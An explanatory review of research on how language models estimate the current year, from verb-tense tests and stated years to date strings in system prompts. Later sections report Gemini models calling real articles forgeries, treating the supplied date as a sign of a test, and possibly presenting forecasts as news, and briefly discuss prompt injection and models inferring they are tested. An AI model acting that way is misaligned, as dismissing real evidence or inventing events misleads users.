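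In Claude Code, the model subtracted its January 2026 cutoff from the date in its context and got a gap of about four months. In the chat app, it expressed confidence that its system prompt gave the date as 9 May 2026, but less confidence that the date was true, since someone might be running a test with a frozen date. It suggested checking the date against a current news headline or a reliable timestamp.

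These answers don't show that the models could estimate the date unaided, because all four contexts already contained it. The models only had to subtract one date in the context from another. sphelps also acknowledges having no direct evidence that the models described their hidden instructions accurately, though their descriptions seemed plausible.

Some of the inferences could work without a stated date. In the chat app, Claude noted that its system prompt called it Claude Opus 4.7. It reasoned that the model must have been released after its training data ended, so the present must be later than January 2026. It also used the digits "20251001" in the full name of Claude Haiku 4.5 to date that model's release to about October 2025. Both clues set an earliest possible date for the present, as a pasted document does.

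In Claude Code, the model detected that the computer was running Linux 7.0, an operating system whose version number rises every couple of months. It estimated that the version at its cutoff was roughly 6.13 and inferred that newer versions had been released since then. It gave this inference only medium confidence, because the computer might have had an unusual version, and listed it as the top claim to check.

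The inference was sensible, but it relied on a memory that was about a year out of date. Linux 6.13 came out in January 2025, and several newer versions followed before the model's cutoff in January 2026. We would expect this mistake if a model has read less about the last months before its cutoff. If the model used the version number to estimate how long ago its training data ended, it would count a year of Linux development from before the cutoff as if it had happened afterwards. Its estimate of the present would then be too late, even though the same shortage of recent data tends to make its estimate of the cutoff too early.

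## What year do models assume when nothing tells them?

Most prompts do not ask a model to reason about the date, and many contain no clues to it. The model still has to write as if some year were the present. If a user asks who the British prime minister is, the model names one, and if it continues a sentence about 2024, it has to choose between "was" and "will be". The year a model treats as current in such cases is its *default year*.

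In August 2026, van Adrichem and colleagues published detailed measurements of the year models assume by default. They inferred this year from the verbs a model predicts and, separately, asked the model what year it is. In the finished OLMo 2 assistants, the two methods give similar years. But the two results come from different stages of training, and changing one usually doesn't change the other.

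### Reading the year from verb tense

The tense test uses the opening of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there". The researchers recorded the probabilities of five next words, counting "was" and "were" as past and "is", "are" and "will" as present or future. Somebody writing in 2023 would continue "In 1960 there" with "was" and "In 2040 there" with "will". The tense-based year is the first year in the range tested, here 1950 to 2050, for which

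p(past) < p(present or future)

Present and future share a category because English often doesn't distinguish them. For example, "In 2025 there is" can continue with "an election scheduled". In each of the 13 base models, the five words together accounted for over 90 per cent of the probability on average.

The exact wording mattered little, as six other openings gave a similar switch, including the odd "In the magic show in 2024, there magically". The researchers also scored whole sentences that put the verb before the year, such as "The party was fun in 2015" and "The party is fun in 2015", and again found a change around the training cutoff.

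The table shows seven of the 13 models. Its last column gives the estimate from the perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues, which finds the monthly edition of Wikipedia that a model predicts best.

| Base model | Training cutoff | Tense-based year | Best-predicted Wikipedia edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | September 2020 | 2020 | March 2020 |
| GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | 2019 | March 2020 |
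| OLMo 7B | February/March 2023 | 2022 | February/March 2020 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | 2021 | June 2019 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | 2023 | October 2018 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | 2024 | September 2018 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 | May 2019 |

Across all 13 models, the tense-based year was 0.85 years from the cutoff on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method. The 0.85 is less impressive than it looks, because every cutoff falls in either 2020 or 2023, and answering "2023" for every model would have given an average error of 1.15 years. The separation between the two groups is more convincing. All five models with a 2020 cutoff gave 2019 or 2020, and all eight with a 2023 cutoff gave 2021 to 2024.

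A version with months ("In January 2023 there") reduced the average error to 0.75 years. More than half of the remaining error came from OLMo 2 7B, for which this version gave January 2029.

The comparison with the perplexity method is a little unfair because Cheng and colleagues (2024) were measuring something else. Their effective cutoff applies to one source of text at a time and can differ between sources within a single model. When they tested models whose web data ended in early 2020 on *New York Times* articles, perplexity began to rise at about that date, as expected. Wikipedia is harder because old versions of its articles remain all over the web. FalconRW's developers excluded every page from Wikipedia's own site, but the model still predicted versions from around January 2020 best because other sites had copied the articles.

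The perplexity method was six months off for the five models with a 2020 cutoff. For the eight later models, it was off by about four years on average, while the tense test was off by a little over one. The Wikipedia edition that a newer model predicts best is therefore a poor guide to when its training data ends.

### Where the tense-based year comes from

The training data for the OLMo 2 models is public, so researchers can trace the tense-based year to its source. Between the first and second stages of pretraining, the tense-based year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the 1B model and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7B model.

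Van Adrichem and colleagues then counted verb tenses in the training texts in two ways. The first count covered only the exact string "In [year] there" followed by one of the five verbs, and the second covered any sentence containing both "in [year]" and one of the verbs. They applied the same rule to these counts to find the year that the texts alone imply.

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
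| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Exact string in the training texts | 2020 | 2024 |
| Same sentence in the training texts | 2017 | 2023 |

In the 1B model, the tense-based year stayed between 2020 and 2022 throughout the first stage of training and at 2023 or 2024 in the second, and this later year persisted through post-training. A table of counts, which cannot hold beliefs about the present, also produces a tense-based year that moves in the same direction at the same point.

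### Asking for the year

The other measurement is the *stated year*. The researchers wrote ten unfinished texts for base models, such as "Today, the year is", and ten matching instructions for assistants. They took the most probable year for each prompt and averaged the ten.

Base models gave scattered answers. After its second training stage, OLMo 2 1B averaged 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years, and it gave its chosen year a probability of only about 6 per cent. The 7B model averaged 2016, with a standard deviation of 3.8 years. Neither average is near the cutoff. Base models could still have a default year that these results don't show, because several of the prompts ask for a story, and a story can take place in any year.

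Training on example conversations removed the scatter. Both models then gave 2023 for all ten prompts, with an average probability of 60 per cent in the 1B model and 52.5 per cent in the 7B model. Later stages of post-training changed little. The most frequent year in the example conversations was also 2023, which suggests that the models learned the answer from them.

To test this, van Adrichem and colleagues retrained the 1B model on altered conversations. First they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76 per cent of the data. The retrained model consistently gave 2021, with a probability of 19 per cent. So practice in answering questions is enough to make a model settle on one year, but the years in the conversations influence which one. Next they shifted all the years in the conversations by a fixed amount, and the model's answer shifted with them. After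 a shift of 200 years, the model answered 2223.

Even without tampering, the year a model states matches its training data better than it matches the present. OLMo 2's pretraining texts run to December 2023, and training takes time, so an answer of "2023" was almost certainly out of date before anyone could use the assistant.

A model's stated training cutoff can also be a learned answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denies knowledge of any events from November 2023 onward, consistent with its cutoff. The paper warns that a model's actual knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date.

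### Do the two years share a mechanism?

Both years end up near 2023 in the OLMo 2 assistants, so they might come from one internal estimate. To look for this estimate in OLMo 2 7B, the researchers ran pairs of prompts such as "In 1950, there" and "In 2040, there". They swapped activations between the two prompts along a single direction, as Emneby and colleagues did with birth years, and checked whether the predicted tense changed to match. They searched for the direction along which a swap would change the tense.

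It found a direction that worked at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22. Swapping along a random direction gave the expected tense in only 14 per cent of cases, which is the share of pairs in which both years take the same tense. In a copy of the network with random weights, no direction worked.

In several early layers, the direction seems to register any number that looks like a year, not only dates. When the researchers took the replacement from a sum such as "4 - 3 + 1741 is", swaps in those layers still worked over 90 per cent of the time. The effect faded in later layers, where the direction appears to become more specific to dates.

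For the stated year, the researchers used a cruder method: they set the output of parts of the network to zero, five layers at a time, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for a particular year. In the tense test, the tokens of the year mattered most in the early layers. When the model had to name the current year, the first token often mattered most, even if it had nothing to do with time. The other important tokens and layers varied between wordings such as "What is the current year?" and "Date today:".

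This is decent evidence that the two answers depend on different computations, but it comes from one model with seven billion parameters. The comparison is also uneven because the prompts for the tense test all contain a year, while the prompts for the stated year leave it out and so have no equivalent token on which a mechanism could centre. A consistent pathway may exist even though this method did not find one.

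Facts that change over time also seem to work differently from tense. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) tests whether changing the year in a question adds the same vector to the activations for any person or organisation. The researchers estimated that vector from other subjects and added it to the activations for a new one. This reproduced only a small part of the effect of changing the year in the question.

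### Can developers change both years at once?

A developer updating a model's default year would want both its grammar and its answers to reflect the change. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried three methods on versions of OLMo 2 1B.

The simplest was a system prompt giving the current year, tested with all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A version trained with a similar system prompt gave the prompt's year in 94.6 per cent of cases, and a version without that training did so in 50.7 per cent. The tense-based year matched in only 1.7 and 1.4 per cent of cases, respectively. It always fell between 2019 and 2030, so it could match only when the prompt's year was in that range.

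The second method was the training on shifted conversations described above. The third edited the weights directly, with one technique that rewrites a single fact ("The current year is…") and another that rewrites many links between years and tenses. Each cell below gives the stated year, then the tense-based year.

| Target year | System prompt | Shifted conversations | Editing the stated year | Editing links to tense |
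|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988, 2022 | 1988, 2020 | 1988, 2023 | 2023, 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005, 2020 | 2005, 2020 | 2005, 2023 | 2023, 1999 |
| 2029 | 2029, 2029 | 2030, 2029 | 2029, 2022 | 2023, 2029 |
| 2058 | 2058, 2030 | 2058, 2050 | 2058, 2022 | 2023, 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223, 2023 | 2223, 2022 | 2223, 2020 | 2022, 2223 |

Editing the links to tense brought the tense-based year within six years of all eight target years, but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. Editing the stated year changed that year without changing the tense-based one.

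The shifted conversations hardly affected the tense-based year when the target was in the past, but moved it to 2040 for a target of 2041 and to 2050 for a target of 2058. A likely reason is that the original training data has an enormous number of past-tense sentences about the 1990s but few sentences about the 2030s and 2040s, so a modest number of new ones can change the tense for those later decades.

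In these two successes, the first crossing came near the target, but the models' tenses fit poorly over the full range of years. The researchers compared each model's tenses for every year from 1900 to 2250 with a perfect switch from past to future at the target. The average losses were 1.24 and 1.52, both worse than the 0.69 that a model would score by giving past and future equal probability in every year.

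They also tested system prompts on nine newer models from Google and Alibaba. The table gives the percentage of the 351 target years that each model matched exactly.

| Model | Stated year | Tense-based year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1 | 39.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6 | 31.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6 | 25.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5 | 36.2 |
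| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100 | 53.3 |

These models did not all behave like OLMo 2. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 2B, the tense-based year followed the prompt slightly or considerably more often than the stated year did. Qwen 3.5 27B moved its tense-based year to the exact target more than half the time, so not all language models resist prompting. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Gemma 3 27B did worse than Gemma 3 12B on both measures. The largest commercial models of late 2026 might do much better than any of these, but nobody appears to have published results for them on this test.

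### Which year do factual answers come from?

A model's answers to questions about the world imply a third default year, which tends to be earlier than the other two. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected 20,148 undated questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. The default year is the one whose correct answers best match the model's.

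For Llama 2 70B, which has a cutoff of September 2022, that year was 2019. Its answers scored 17.2 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers for 2022, and 55.9 when the researchers accepted the correct answer for any year. The model had evidently learned many answers that were correct at some point, but it often gave an old one. Dhingra and colleagues had noticed this averaging over years in 2021.

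Zhao and colleagues then trained the model on 5,000 of these questions with their 2022 answers, again without mentioning a date. Its score for 2022 on new questions rose 62 per cent, to 27.9. The extra training can't have taught it all of those facts, because the test questions came from different Wikipedia pages. Training a model on the same kind of questions with answers from random years did not make it more up to date. A model's factual default year therefore seems to be partly a tendency that a little training can change. But 2019 remained the easiest year to train towards, probably because the web contained less about later years.

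The year a model assumes can also change without further training. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025), in *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, added vectors made from phrases such as "The year is 2022" to the activations of Llama 2 models. Asked for the current prime minister of Japan, the 7B model normally named Yoshihide Suga, who left office in 2021. With the vector for 2022, it named his successor, Fumio Kishida. On a larger set of questions, the method worked about as well as the extra training.

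Van Adrichem and colleagues later found a similar preference for old answers in OLMo 2. They asked about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, and worked out which years each answer fitted. The base models gave the answer that was current at the cutoff 4 per cent of the time, gave a real but older answer 81 per cent of the time, and made one up the rest of the time. After training on example conversations, the models gave the current answer 25 per cent of the time and declined to answer 54 per cent of the time.

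Even the date at which a model's knowledge ends varies with the kind of fact tested. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on monthly inflation rates, share prices and interest-rate decisions in the United States. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance for figures after mid-2021, although Meta gives its cutoff as December 2023. The model still claimed to know figures up to early 2023. GPT-5 understated its knowledge, claiming to know 38 per cent of the answers but getting 76 per cent right.

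The same Llama model's scores on Pęzik and colleagues' news questions dropped in February 2023 and again in September 2023. The difference from mid-2021 is not surprising, since an exact monthly inflation rate is harder to remember than a major news story.

The drop in February 2023 may reflect the questions more than the model. Eleven models from nine developers, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 27B, show a drop within the same week or so. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such early drops could mark separate stages of training, but nine developers are unlikely to have ended a stage at the same time. A change in the news sources or in the difficulty of the questions seems a better explanation.

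### A reference year in judgements of similarity

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, looked for a default year without asking about the present or about any event. They had 12 models rate how similar pairs of years are, using every year from 1525 to 2524. People tend to perceive differences in proportion to size, so that 510 seems closer to 500 than 20 does to 10. Li and colleagues proposed that larger models treat years in this way, but measure them from a reference year R. For two years i and j on the same side of R, the distance is

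d(i, j) = | log|R − i| − log|R − j| |

With R = 2025, the distance between 2020 and 2015 is about 0.69, and the distance between 1925 and 1920 is about 0.05. Both pairs are five years apart, but the older pair seems more alike. This formula fitted most models' ratings better than the two alternatives, which treated the years as plain numbers or as strings of digits.

Li and colleagues fixed R at 2025 for this comparison, so the result does not show that the models assumed 2025. They also estimated each model's reference year by finding where neighbouring years seemed least alike. The estimates were 2024 for GPT-4o, 2020 for Qwen2.5 72B, 2012 for Qwen2.5 14B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B. The Llama estimate is more than a decade before that model's cutoff. Li and colleagues caution that other properties of the years affect these estimates.

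A reference year of this kind may mark the period people have written about most distinctively. Li and colleagues found that year embeddings from separate models also cluster in the distant past and the future. They attribute the similarity of future years to a lack of documented events. A model trained on this writing would distinguish recent years most sharply even if it had no default year.

### Whose present does the tense test measure?

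The tense-based year could be the model's own estimate of the present. It could also be a summary of when the authors of its training texts were writing. The equation for mixtures of writing dates shows how the authors alone could produce it. For a sentence beginning "In y there", with w for the year of writing,

p(past) = Σ_w p(w | "In y there") · p(past | y, w)

Suppose writers always use the past tense for years before their own and the present or future tense for their own year and later ones. Then p(past) is the share of these sentences that people wrote after year y. The tense-based year is the first year for which this share drops below half.

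For example, suppose the training data ends in December 2023 and contains 20 sentences beginning "In 2021 there" written in 2021 or earlier and 40 written later, so most use the past tense. It also contains 30 sentences beginning "In 2022 there" written in 2022 or earlier and 25 written in 2023, so most do not use the past tense, and the tense-based year is 2022. A model could learn these proportions without having any estimate of the present date.

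This reading also explains the direction of the errors. Authors had little time to look back on the last year or two before the cutoff, so the share can fall below half too early. It is unlikely to fall too late, because no training text was written after the cutoff. Of the 13 base models, eight had a tense-based year before their cutoff year, four matched it and only OLMo 2 7B had a later one.

Some evidence also supports the other reading. The switch between tenses appears in many different sentences, and a single direction in the activations controls it, as might happen if the model had a compact internal estimate of the present. The switch also persists after post-training, when the model no longer writes as an arbitrary web author. However, the swapping experiment varied the year in the sentence, not the present with which the model might compare it. It shows that the network registers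 whether a year calls for "was" or "will", which is expected under both readings.

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested whether the default year extends beyond grammar by replacing the year with an event. They used 29 openings about events from 2010 to 2028, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those Games were more than two years away for a model whose data ends in 2023, so an estimate of the present should favour "will". Both OLMo 2 models preferred the past tense for every event, and the preference was stronger after training on example conversations.

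That failure is evidence against models having a general sense of the present that they apply to whatever they write about. But the evidence is weak, because however good a model's estimate of the present is, it also has to know when an event takes place to choose the right tense. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (Herel, Mikolov and colleagues, 2024) tested this knowledge with more than 8,000 news events from 2018 to 2024, checking which date made each headline most probable. The best model picked the right year 55 per cent of the time, and models with about a billion weights were right at most a third of the time. The wording of the prompt may also have biased that first result, since "During the…" usually introduces something that has already happened.

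The event test is a problem for the authors' interpretation too. Anyone who wrote about the Milan and Cortina Games before 2024 was writing about the future, so a model that had fully learned those writers' habits should also have preferred "will". The models seem to have learned a link between tense and the digits of a year, but not to have extended it reliably to events.

On balance, the authors' reading is more plausible for the OLMo 2 models, because simple counts of their training texts come close to the same years. The retraining on shifted conversations also supports it. When those conversations placed the present in 1988, the assistant said the year was 1988 but still used verb tenses as if it were 2020.

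## What happens when the prompt supplies a date or later events?

The software around many chatbots takes the date from a computer's clock and writes it into the system prompt, so the model doesn't have to fall back on a default year. The model reads this date like the rest of its context and does not track the time. If the software never updates the date, the model still has the same one a week later.

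Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Haiku 3* (2024) contains an early example of a prompt that supplies the date. Its second sentence gives the current date, using a placeholder that the software fills in. The prompt then states that the model's knowledge ends in August 2023 and instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if they were talking to someone from the current date.

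Open models often get the date from a *chat template*, code that comes with a model and arranges messages into the model's input format. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) found that recent templates from Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and OpenAI add a date, almost always by reading the clock when a request arrives.

Companies that run models for other people can add a date too. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3, whose template contains no date. They reached the model through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, and left the system prompt empty. The model had no internet access, yet it correctly gave the date as 10 July 2026. A developer who sends the Moon-landing article with an empty system prompt may therefore be sending today's date without knowing it.

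### Missing, stale and wrong dates

Without a date line, a model falls back on its default year. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct date on Google's consumer website but kept giving the date as May of the previous year in AI Studio, the company's site for developers. Another user shared a picture from a security camera, and the model responded that the year was wrong. After some persuasion, it responded as if it were April 2024 and the messages came from 2025. These are anecdotes, but since both sites used the same model, the difference between them probably comes from their software.

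A date in the prompt can also become outdated during a conversation. Anthropic said its apps give Claude the date at the start of every conversation. If the software does this only once, a conversation that begins on 31 December 2026 and resumes on 2 January 2027 still has the December date at the top, and the model will probably take "this year" to mean 2026.

A template that inserts the current date at every request has the opposite problem, because the software resends the whole conversation under the new date each time. If a user writes "my flight leaves today" just before midnight and continues just after, the message about the flight appears under the next day's date. Timestamping each message would solve both problems.

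The line can also be wrong from the start. Zahran and colleagues note that the template for Llama 3.1 does not use the computer's clock, so the model gets the same date every day unless the developer sets it. A computer with a faulty clock may supply 1 January 1970, the day from which many systems count time.

### On most tasks, the date is noise

A date can change a model's answer even if the model does not use it as a date. Let q be a question in geometry, a its correct answer and d the date in the prompt. The answer is the same on every day, so

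I(a; d | q) = 0

The clock had zero value in shuffled training for the same reason. A perfect predictor would ignore the date here. But a real model's activations depend on every token in the context, so replacing "26 June" with "27 June" slightly changes the calculation of every later prediction. If two answers are almost equally probable, this can change which one ranks higher.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the effect in nine open models. They gave each model the same questions once for each date in 2024, changing only the date in the system prompt. They used a language model to check that no answer depended on the date. The table gives the difference between each model's scores on its best and worst dates, in percentage points.

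| Task | Average over models | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (three benchmarks) | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 7.8 | 14.4 |
| Writing Python functions (HumanEval) | 4.8 | 7.3 |

The gaps were larger in mathematics, where the models wrote out their reasoning. A different word near the beginning can change the later steps and then the result. In multiple choice, the researchers read the answer from the probabilities for a single token, so the date has less opportunity to affect it.

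These figures exaggerate the usual day-to-day variation because they compare the best and worst of 366 dates. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, the best and worst dates were 2.1 points apart, but the standard deviation was about half a point. The largest multiple-choice gap, 6.1 points, came from a benchmark with 198 questions, so it was a difference of 12 questions.

No part of the year produced better scores than another. Across 27 combinations of model and multiple-choice benchmark, the median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02. A date that raised a model's score on one benchmark was about as likely to lower it on another, and dates that helped one model did not reliably help others. When the researchers removed the date, every multiple-choice score was within the range seen with dates.

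Changing the date mostly affected questions on which the model was unsure. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average probability of 84 per cent to answers that stayed the same on every date, and 42 per cent to answers that changed. Its accuracy varied about as much across six wordings of the system prompt as it did across dates. The model seems sensitive to small changes in the prompt generally, including the date, which changes automatically every day.

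Zahran and colleagues looked at individual questions instead of total scores. They tested six open models on 96 questions from each of four benchmarks, with nine different dates between 2024 and 2026 in the prompt. When the prompt changed from one of these dates to another, a median of 6.6 per cent of answers switched between correct and incorrect, while the score changed by a median of only 2.3 points. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3 per cent of answers, about as many as changing the number of questions processed at once.

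The small change in score is what we would expect from noise. Of 96 items, 6.6 per cent is about six. If each of these six were equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the score would change by 1.9 items on average, or 2.0 points, which is close to the measured 2.3.

Models varied widely around this average. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model switched on 2.7 per cent of items, while the three-billion-parameter SmolLM3 switched on 15.9 per cent. An unlucky choice of dates can also change a score substantially. On an instruction-following test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 49.0 per cent under one plausible date and 72.9 per cent under another.

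Some dates lowered accuracy more, and the models sometimes responded to the date's meaning. Zahran and colleagues searched about 3.7 million date strings for those that changed a model's output most. A date in the year 3846 lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on their selection from MMLU by 36.5 points. The Llama template prints the model's cutoff, December 2023, just above the date, and the model sometimes refused to answer because the two were so far apart. On two benchmarks, dates in 1963 turned some of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B's right answers wrong, and 61 per cent of those wrong answers were refusals.

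But the year alone did not cause these losses. When the researchers fixed the day at 14 July and tried years from 1 to 9999, Llama 3.1 8B never lost more than 5.2 points on MMLU or GSM8K. The exact date string seems to matter too. 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, which a faulty clock might supply, had effects similar to those of random dates.

Neither study shows that models detect when they are running or have preferences about it. People who compare models can address the problem by removing the date from the prompt or holding it constant, and recording which they did. Zahran and colleagues checked eleven widely used evaluation packages and leaderboards, and none held the date constant by default.

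### Having a date without using it

Testing whether a model uses a date requires questions whose answers depend on it. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects rules and recommendations that authorities later reversed. For example, American courts deferred to federal agencies' reading of unclear laws under the *Chevron* doctrine until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. An old document explaining the doctrine would support a correct answer to a question asked in 2020 but a wrong answer to the same question asked in 2025.

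For 50 such reversals, the researchers gave four models the same old document and question, once with a date when the document still applied and once with a later date. Changing the date made little difference to the answers. When the prompt also stated when the old rule stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 cases when a sentence gave this information and in all 50 when a table did. The two smaller models improved less.

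Ahmed and colleagues rightly conclude that having information about time differs from using it correctly, but their comparison does not test only whether a model uses the date. When the prompt gives only a date, the model also has to remember when the rule changed. Llama 3.1's training data ends before the Supreme Court's ruling, so some of the failures may come from missing knowledge.

The large models use the current date when the prompt contains everything they need. In up to 20 cases where a model had correctly switched its answer, the researchers copied its activations at the current date from one version of the prompt into the other. In Llama 3.1 70B, this multiplied the odds of one answer against the other by about 2,500. Doing the same at the date of the old document had almost no effect. The same parts of the network also helped with comparisons unrelated to time, such as whether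 a number is above a threshold.

System prompts can also change one behaviour while having little effect on another. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that in OLMo 2 1B, the year in the prompt determined the model's stated year in 94.6 per cent of cases, but the year implied by its use of tense in only 1.7 per cent.

A much simpler failure became public in January 2026, when people asked chatbots whether 2027 was next year. Futurism (2026) quotes an answer from AI Overviews, Google's summaries above its search results. According to the answer, 2027 was not next year because it was "two years away from the current year (2026)", and next year was 2028. Mint reports another version, which gave the current year as 2025.

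The version in Mint is consistent but starts from an out-of-date year, whereas the version in Futurism has the right year but the wrong gap. Two years would have been correct in 2025, so that answer seems to combine the new date with a calculation from the old one.

ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began with "No" and then corrected themselves. Immediately after its "No", Claude gave the full date, 15 January 2026, and said that next year would be 2027. The chatbots may have made this mistake because they chose "No" before writing out the date or doing the subtraction. In text from before 2026, "no" was the right answer to this question, so the first word may reflect a pattern learned from that text, while the later words use the date. Gemini 3 answered correctly in both outlets' tests.

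### Refusing to accept the date

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 before its release and could not get it to accept that the year was 2025. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review of the model, quotes his account. When Karpathy showed the model articles and pictures from 2025, it replied that they were fake. It described real Wikipedia entries as AI-generated and listed the supposed giveaways. When he gave it image search results, it cited small details in the thumbnails as signs of forgery.

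Karpathy then noticed that the search tool was off. Once it was on, the model searched the internet and accepted that he had been right. Press coverage included Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ran only through 2024.

This is weaker evidence about the model itself because Karpathy thought he had been given an early version with an outdated system prompt. If that prompt contained an old date, the only evidence against it was the user's claims and files.

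That explanation does not apply to the examples in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, from February 2026. The model had search results, and its reasoning mentions that the prompt gave the current time as 12 February 2026. It treated the date as further evidence that someone was testing how it handled invented scenarios. When the user asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, the model considered whether the system clock was wrong, the user wanted predictions, or the setting was fictional. In another case, it classified GPT-5.2, a model already in use, as part of a trend of hypothetical future models.

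The final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the disbelief mainly added time and tokens. But in the question about surprising events, the model concluded that the user wanted a forecast presented as news. A model that proceeds this way might fill gaps in its search results with invented events.

Google's advice to developers suggests that the problem extended beyond a few conversations and that supplying the date alone was not enough. For Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends telling the model to follow the supplied date when it writes search queries, and adding "Remember it is 2026 this year." It also recommends stating that the model's knowledge ends in January 2025.

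Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, notes that the system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Willison explains that without this statement the model would deny that Trump was president, because it had learned that he falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. The true statement about 2025 resembled a false one that was common in the model's training data.

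Anthropic removed the sentence for Opus 4.7, which has a reliable cutoff of January 2026. Newer training data solves this kind of problem for past events, but the next surprising event can cause it again. The evidence of outright disbelief in the date comes mainly from Gemini models and runs only to early 2026. There is little published evidence on how often the newest models of late 2026 make this mistake.

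### Why a future date suggests fiction

Disbelieving a date after the training cutoff can be reasonable for a model that predicts text. All of its training texts were written by the cutoff, so a later date on one of them can't be the date it was written. The text may be a science-fiction story, a forecast written as a news report from the future, or a page with a typing error. Magazines also put next month's date on their covers, but this explains only dates shortly after the cutoff.

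The probability that a dated page in the training data is genuine drops abruptly at the cutoff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for each month before the cutoff the data contains 10,000 news pages written and dated in that month, and ten pages of fiction, forecasts or errors with the same date. A page dated to one of those months then has a 99.9 per cent probability of being genuine. If the last month has only 1,000 genuine pages, the probability is still 99.0 per cent. For the month after the cutoff, the data contains ten pages of fiction, forecasts or errors and no genuine pages, so the probability is zero.

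A base model has seen future dates only in texts such as fiction and forecasts, so a future date is evidence of a text's genre. When the model continues a report dated March 2027, the best prediction under its training distribution is whatever a novelist or forecaster would have written. The model may show no visible disbelief and continue with the flying taxis and tidy plots of fiction about the future.

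A real report should still provide evidence of being real. Let G be the hypothesis that the material in the context is genuine and S the hypothesis that someone staged it. For independent pieces of evidence e₁ to eₙ,

p(G | e) / p(S | e) = [p(G) / p(S)] · Πᵢ [p(eᵢ | G) / p(eᵢ | S)]

where Π means that the ratios are multiplied together. If each of ten news reports is twice as likely under G as under S, together they multiply the odds in favour of G by 1,024. This is enough to overcome odds of 100 to 1 against it, like those in the earlier example of prior shift.

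But if S is a perfect simulation of the real world, it predicts every report as well as G does, so each ratio is one and no number of reports changes the odds. This fits Karpathy's account, where each new article became another supposed forgery. Search results may have worked better because a user can fake a picture much more easily than the output of the model's own search tool. They lose this advantage if the model might be in a simulated test, since whoever runs the test could control the search tool.

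A model has some reason to doubt the date in its prompt, because researchers do give models false dates. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used dates in 2024 for models that came out in 2025. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried 351 years, of which at most one was the current year. A model that doubted the date would have been right in almost all of these runs. In ordinary use the date is usually correct, so how much a model should doubt it depends on whether the model is being tested, which it also has to infer.

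### What post-training has to change

In pretraining text, a date after the cutoff is a sign of fiction, so post-training has to teach the model that a date in the system prompt normally comes from a clock and applies to the whole conversation. Texts within the conversation, such as a draft of a novel set in 2040, still have their own dates.

The examples for this training need dates later than most of the pretraining data. Developers can write new conversations about recent events, but not about events that will happen after release. They can still use invented later events to teach the general pattern that a reliable search result about an unfamiliar event usually means the world has changed. In the comments on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, one reader suggested training a series of small weight updates for different time periods and applying a new one each month.

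A date in the prompt also has to affect the rest of the answer. If a model's cutoff is June 2026 and the prompt gives a date in December, the answer should account for likely new products and office-holders, and the model should search before calling something the latest version.

Some forms of post-training could make disbelief worse. Another commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wondered whether the disbelief is a side effect of teaching models to resist *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document. As the commenter understands it, such attacks often work by getting a model to believe strange things about its situation, and news from after the cutoff can look equally strange. This is speculation, but the two aims are in tension, because a model should be suspicious of a web page that gives it orders while still being willing to learn from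 that page who won an election.

Post-training should make models less sensitive to the date on tasks unrelated to time. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models may be sensitive to it because developers use a fixed system prompt during post-training. If so, it might help to train models on the same questions with many different dates and reward the same correct answers. Neither they nor Zahran and colleagues tested this.

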